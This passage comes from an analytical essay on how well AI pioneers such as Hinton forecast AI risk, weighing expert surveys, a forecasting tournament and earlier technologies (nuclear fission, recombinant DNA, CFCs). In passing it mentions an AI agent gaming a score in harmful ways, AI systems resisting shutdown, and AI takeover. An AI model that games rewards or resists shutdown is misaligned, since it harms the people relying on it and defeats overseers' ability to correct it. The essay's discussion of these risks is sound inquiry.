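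For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace and four colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. About a fifth of those contacted, 352 people, responded. Taken together, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, they gave a 50 per cent chance within 122 years. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's forecast. Region of origin mattered more, with respondents from Asia expecting machines that could outperform people at every task in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

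Citations and seniority are the closest these studies come to measuring whether somebody is a creator. Grace and colleagues found that eminent researchers gave much the same dates as everyone else, but couldn't test whose forecasts were more accurate because the dates hadn't arrived. Eminent researchers might have been right more often on other questions.

Later surveys show that the answers are unstable. AI Impacts asked a larger group in 2022 when machines would outperform people at every task, and got a date of about 2060. When it asked 2,778 researchers in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the date moved to 2047. According to Field, roughly 40 per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. Hinton's figure is therefore not unusual among people who publish on machine learning, but this doesn't show that it is accurate.

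### A tournament for forecasters

The closest comparison of technical experts with skilled forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Tetlock, ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win money for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

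The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups' estimates hardly moved closer after months of argument, although each group knew what the other thought and why.

In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given an AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9 per cent. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and experts about 25 per cent.

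Knowledge of the field did help people forecast AI progress. This is the best evidence that the pioneers' defenders have, but the experts included few if any creators, and they were still, in a sense, surprised by three results in four. It also doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, since the people who forecast the near future best were as worried about the distant future as those who forecast badly.

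The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, which it surveys repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a round held in April and May. The median respondent gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, defined as AI that outdoes the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it did arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts have so far erred by expecting progress to be too slow, which weakens the argument that Hinton's timelines are too short because most experts disagree with him.

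Backpropagation and RLHF have perhaps a couple of dozen creators, and most of them have never published a dated forecast about AI, so even a perfect study of them would have very little data. No study supports trusting Hinton's forecasts, or distrusting them, on the grounds that he is a creator.

### Why extinction forecasts can't be scored

Suppose one person gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction by some date and another gives 1 per cent. The date passes and everyone is alive. The first person had given this outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so it favours the second by a factor of

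0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

That is very little evidence, since it would take about 24 independent results of this kind to favour the second person by a factor of ten, and there is only one human species to test the forecasts on. Extinction would have favoured the first person by a factor of ten at once, but nobody would have been left to update their beliefs. Common Dreams quotes Hinton making a similar point about control, that if AI takes over, people can't say, "Let's rerun the game."

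The longer a forecast's horizon, the less evidence each year's outcome provides about its accuracy. A headline in Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* gives Hinton's warning a horizon of 30 years. If the risk is spread evenly over that time, each year of survival favours a forecast of 1 per cent over one of 10 per cent by a factor of only about 1.003. People who say each year that the doomsayers have been proved wrong are therefore overstating very weak evidence.

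More extreme forecasts are easier to test. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate of an existential catastrophe as 99 per cent and describes LeCun's as effectively zero. Survival would favour LeCun's forecast over Yampolskiy's by a factor of about 100, but only once Yampolskiy's deadline had passed, and he hasn't set one that most of his readers will live to see. Huang's view, as Geo News puts it, that there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030 can be tested much sooner. If he is right, the result will favour his forecast by a factor of about 1.05 over a forecast of 10 per cent for the decade from 2026. A forecast of 1 per cent by 2030 would do almost as well as his.

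Forecasters can try to get around the problem by scoring shorter-term questions that should bear on the long-term one. The tournament included such questions, but accuracy on them showed no connection to people's forecasts on the long-term one. Perhaps they were the wrong questions. Better ones would cover the steps that Hinton thinks could lead to a catastrophe, such as AI systems resisting shutdown or companies continuing to release models they can't control.

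### Is the warners' record "horrible"?

According to Scribner, Huang told Klein that the track record of people who predict doom is "literally horrible." The prediction about radiologists is one good example. It also supports his complaint that alarming predictions can put young people off a career, since it did put off some medical students.

In 2016, Hinton predicted that a technology would work very well, not that it would cause a catastrophe, and he didn't become publicly alarmed until 2023. The forecast is evidence that he can be badly overconfident about how fast institutions will change, which should lower confidence in what he says about mass unemployment. It has much less bearing on his claims about whether a superintelligent system could be controlled.

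Other people who have warned about AI risk have mixed forecasting records. Yudkowsky wrote around 2000 that he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, which did not happen. He later forecast AI's performance on the Mathematical Olympiad more accurately than Christiano did. The tournament's AI experts were more worried than its superforecasters and less wrong about AI progress. Safety researchers had warned for years that agents might pursue a score in harmful ways, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, but they did not predict when this would happen. LeCun, one of the most prominent sceptics, made two of the clearest mistakes about language models.

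"Horrible" fairly describes some of the warners' best-known predictions about timing and jobs, but not the group's predictions as a whole. Hardly any of the forecasts about extinction have reached their dates, so the warners' record on extinction can't yet be called good or bad.

### Hinton's prediction for 2027

Hinton predicted in a *Guardian* interview that "we'll see Chernobyl" by the end of 2027. Other people can soon check this prediction, unlike his estimate for extinction. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* dates the interview to 3 November 2026.

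Mediafax reports two examples of what he meant: an AI-based attack on electricity generation that causes a massive brownout, and an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. Reports differ on how large the event has to be. NDTV describes a temporary blackout of power or financial systems, while 444.hu, a Hungarian news site, describes a worldwide power cut and the collapse of the global payment system. A regional blackout that lasted an afternoon would fit NDTV's description but not 444.hu's. It would be better to agree on the test before anything happens. A reasonable test would require a major failure of power or finance that affects a whole country or lasts a week, and that investigators attribute mainly to AI rather than to ordinary criminals who used a chatbot to write an email.

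Hinton gave no probability for this prediction, but "we'll see" suggests that he thinks it more likely than not. Suppose he means 80 per cent and a sceptic says 5 per cent. The result would favour the sceptic by 0.95 / 0.20, or nearly five to one, if nothing of the kind happens by the end of 2027, and Hinton by 0.80 / 0.05, or sixteen to one, if it does. People would learn far more about his judgement from either result than from decades of survival after his 10 per cent forecast. But they would learn about his judgement of cyberattacks and fragile infrastructure, not of the risk from a machine that wanted to be rid of people.

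## What the creators of earlier technologies foresaw

Nobody can check Hinton's Chernobyl prediction until the end of 2027. With older technologies, anyone can already compare what the creators said about the dangers with what happened. Nuclear energy, recombinant DNA and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer) are useful cases because people close to each one recorded a definite judgement about its safety. The records show who was right and roughly what they had to know to be right.

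### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who has as good a claim as anyone to have created nuclear physics, discovered the atomic nucleus and in 1919 published the first experiments that turned one element into another. In 1932 two physicists in his Cambridge laboratory built a machine that split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine", in the wording of *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a newspaper version in which he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", but his remark, like Hinton's about radiologists, is better known without its qualification.

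He had done the arithmetic. A lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts when it split (the electronvolt is a unit of energy for particles), but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used

100,000,000 × 1 / 17 = 5.9 million

times as much energy as it released. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, called this "purely a matter of marksmanship". But the marksmanship had to improve almost six-millionfold just to break even.

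Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that year, found a way round the problem. In *England 1933*, he recalls thinking about Rutherford's remark as he walked through London that autumn and suddenly seeing how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could hit two more nuclei, and nobody would have to supply the energy for each hit. One neutron would become two, then four, and about 80 doublings would split a kilogram of uranium. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret.

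Szilard wasn't yet a nuclear physicist, and he told a friend that he "was thrown out" of Rutherford's office when he took an early proposal there. He had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. Wells took the science from a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked out with Rutherford how radioactive elements decay. So the outsider's foresight came partly from a creator. Soddy had written in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", and during the First World War he warned that people had to learn to live without war before anyone released this energy. He and Rutherford had made the same discovery but drew nearly opposite conclusions from it, much as Hinton and LeCun have.

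Szilard's foresight was also incomplete. He thought that first beryllium and then indium might sustain the chain reaction. When indium failed, he wrote to the Admiralty in December 1938 to withdraw the patent. A month later he learned that uranium nuclei could split in two, and he cabled London asking them to ignore his letter. Rutherford, who died in 1937, had been right about what anyone could do with the knowledge of 1933, though he may have been wrong to let people take this as a forecast.

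Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, split uranium in Rome in the mid-1930s without realising it, and thought he had probably made new, heavier elements. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Fermi later called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if people may die of it. Hinton makes the same argument about the bus, and also gives 10 per cent. But physicists could test Fermi's estimate by counting neutrons, whereas nobody knows what to count to test Hinton's. In March and April 1939, teams in Paris and New York found that each split nucleus released between two and four neutrons, which made a chain reaction look feasible. Fermi ran the first one in December 1942.

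Badash and colleagues conclude that scientists have no more foresight than other people, and that their only advantage is being close to the tools that may shape the future. This conclusion fits most of the physicists they studied, who thought in 1939 that a bomb was too distant to worry about, but it slightly underrates the foresight of Soddy and Szilard. In 1936 Rutherford similarly doubted that even the most imaginative scientist could foresee the ultimate effect of a discovery, except in rare cases, and suggested that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to look for harmful applications.

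### Whether a bomb would ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes the worry as hydrogen in air and water fusing into helium. The surviving report, LA-602, by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, deals mainly with the risk from nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, after the first bombs had exploded, so the report records the reasoning but can't have reassured anyone before the first test.

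The three physicists compared how fast nuclear reactions would heat the air with how fast radiation would carry the heat away. If heating were faster at any temperature a bomb could reach, the reaction might spread. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, for instance that nuclei would react whenever they collided. Even then, the air would lose heat faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered.

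Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that the ratio of energy losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, and the bombs of 1945 contained less than 100 kilograms. Even then, light would have carried energy away from the hot electrons and stopped the reaction. The three still wrote that their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they wanted more work on it.

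The creators of the first atomic bombs were right that the bombs wouldn't ignite the air, and hydrogen bombs thousands of times more powerful didn't either. This is as good an example as any in history of creators judging a catastrophic risk well. They could do so because equations they already knew would have governed the catastrophe, and because a worst-case assumption in those equations is easy to recognise.

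The same community got a similar calculation wrong in 1954. American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations in his 2020 book *The Precipice* and notes that the physicists got one right and one wrong.

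### The forecast of an arms race

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished a secret memorandum on the politics of the bomb. James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, who had discovered plutonium. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Without an international agreement, they wrote, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead.

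The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected it to take up to 20 years, partly because he thought the Soviets lacked good uranium ore. Franck and colleagues had thought it very unlikely that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land would have no large reserves. They also knew that Soviet physicists had understood the basic science in 1940. The memorandum hadn't allowed for the spies who helped the Soviet programme, so its forecast of the timing was a little lucky. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) calls the memorandum "a prescient warning of proliferation dangers".

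That verdict is fair on proliferation, but other parts of the forecast have been less accurate. Franck and colleagues thought the arms race was likely to cause a war, and that a lead in bombs wouldn't deter a surprise attack. They knew of only one effective alternative to international control, which was to disperse America's major cities. The United States didn't do this, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It is hard to say how much of that non-use was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

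Other creators had the same technical knowledge and gave the opposite advice. Five days later, a panel of Robert Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Fermi reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they claimed no special competence in the political, social and military problems that the bomb created. Franck's committee also did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on policy, and said they were speaking because they knew of a danger that most people didn't. Compton forwarded the committee's memorandum with a note complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb would save. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, it isn't certain that the Secretary of War ever saw the memorandum.

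Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, looks to this history for insights that could help AI developers. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) considers the two technologies' differences more significant than their similarities, because tens of firms in many countries are developing AI. Franck's committee could reason about a handful of governments and the ore they needed, while someone making a similar forecast about AI has to allow for many more actors, some of whom don't exist yet.

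### Berg's letter and the Asilomar agenda

Recombinant DNA is DNA from one organism that researchers have joined to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford made the first such molecules in the early 1970s, and in 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to copy them inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer virus researcher outside these groups, was the first to raise the alarm. In 1971 he heard that Berg's group planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. He telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

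Three years later Berg led a public appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which Cohen, Boyer and James Watson also signed. The appeal asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories feared that altered *E. coli* could spread the new genes to people, animals and other bacteria, and admitted that this was a "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

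Berg later said in the DNA Learning Center's interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that "we didn't ask for any cessation of the experiments". The letter did ask for one, but only for the two types of experiment. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that all of them observed the moratorium. Time's *Doomsday* found no other case of such self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that could help Germany.

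In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab, and scientists would continue to defer the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

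The NIH began relaxing its precautions within three years, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Researchers had fed volunteers the laboratory strain of *E. coli* and found that it didn't settle in their guts. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the strain couldn't realistically cause an epidemic. In another test, mice that received bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus didn't catch the virus. Berg wrote in 2008 that countless experiments had taken place without a reported incident. The precautions may deserve some credit, but the good record continued after the NIH had lifted most of them, so the creators had probably overestimated this danger. Bacteriologists knew more than the creators of gene splicing did about what a microbe needs to live in a human being.

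The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Berg later explained that they had too little time and that some of these questions were premature. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although the issues went far beyond their technical competence. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha renewed the criticism in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015). They argued that the scientists had decided which risks would count before anyone else had a say, by treating the problem as one of laboratory safety.

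Their complaint has some merit. In the following years a secret Soviet weapons programme deliberately engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, which Berg and his colleagues had feared doing by accident. A four-day meeting that tried to cover weapons and ethics might well have agreed on nothing, and it couldn't have stopped a secret programme. But an outsider with only the Asilomar agenda would have learned what worried molecular biologists about their own laboratories and very little about what governments would do.

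The people who organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development had held an AI conference at Asilomar in 2017, so they evidently had the precedent in mind. No leading AI company stopped training in response. In 1974 most of the relevant scientists worked in universities and depended on public grants, and few would have lost money by waiting. AI companies have investors and rivals, which makes it much harder for the creators of a method to halt its use by asking.

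### Midgley's breath

The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts made CFCs in the 1890s. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928, Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, and his colleagues found that a CFC could replace these gases. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley showed that the CFC was neither very poisonous nor flammable by inhaling a lungful and breathing it out over a candle, which went out.

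Midgley was right on both points. His gas hardly reacts with anything, which made it safe to breathe but also allowed it to damage the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, so it lasts for decades and drifts upwards. He could hardly have known this would matter. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer in the year of the candle demonstration, and no one could measure traces of CFCs in the air until much later.

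James Lovelock, who invented the detector that made this possible, found CFCs all over the Atlantic, and wrote with two colleagues in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. He hadn't invented CFCs and had the best data in the world, but he was wrong too. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas eventually went. In a 1974 paper in *Nature* they concluded that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would split chlorine atoms (Cl) from it, and that these would destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

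Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The other part of their argument was about quantity. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If industry releases the same amount every year, the stock in the air grows until it equals

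amount released per year × average lifetime

The harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) depended on how much was sold as well as on their chemistry. The amount in one refrigerator was harmless, but by 1974 manufacturers were producing hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year, much of it for spray cans. Because CFCs have a lifetime of 100 years, they would build up until the air held a century's worth of emissions.

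DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, disputed for years Molina and Rowland's finding that the chemicals destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland were right about the mechanism, but they had expected a gradual loss. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. No atmospheric model had predicted it, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. Molina and Rowland could estimate the damage from tonnage because every molecule of a CFC behaves alike. Nobody can estimate the danger of AI in a similar way, by counting copies of a model, because the next model may behave differently and people may give it different tools.

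### The pattern, and why three cases can't establish it

These cases suggest that creators judge direct physical hazards better than effects that appear only when a technology spreads. Teller and his colleagues correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Midgley correctly showed that Freon was not flammable, but he did not foresee that it would damage the ozone layer. If the pattern is real, the creator of an AI method would be more reliable on whether a particular model will misbehave in a test than on how its use by a billion people will affect the labour market.

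The pattern doesn't fit even these cases very well. Berg and his colleagues overestimated a direct hazard, the designers of Castle Bravo underestimated one, and Franck's committee predicted the politics of an arms race well. Midgley doesn't fit it either. Before CFCs he had developed leaded petrol and had needed weeks away from work to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, after refinery workers had died from the additive, he rubbed it on his hands in front of reporters and inhaled the fumes to show that it was safe. He knew this direct physical hazard from his own experience, and his company was selling the product.

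Even if all three cases fit the pattern, they would be weak evidence for it. If each had an even chance of fitting by luck, all three would fit one time in eight, and a match is more likely if the pattern was chosen after reading the histories. Writers also return to Rutherford and Midgley because their mistakes make good stories, while few people write about inventors who correctly said that their invention was harmless. Another choice of cases could reverse the result. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, correctly foresaw an effect at scale when he warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of the drug would breed resistant microbes.

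In a fairer test, researchers would list inventions before looking at how they turned out, then collect every dated statement the creators made about the dangers. They would also need to compare the creators with well-informed people who had invented nothing, because a creator's record means little until they know how well Lovelock, Groves and H. G. Wells would have done on the same questions.
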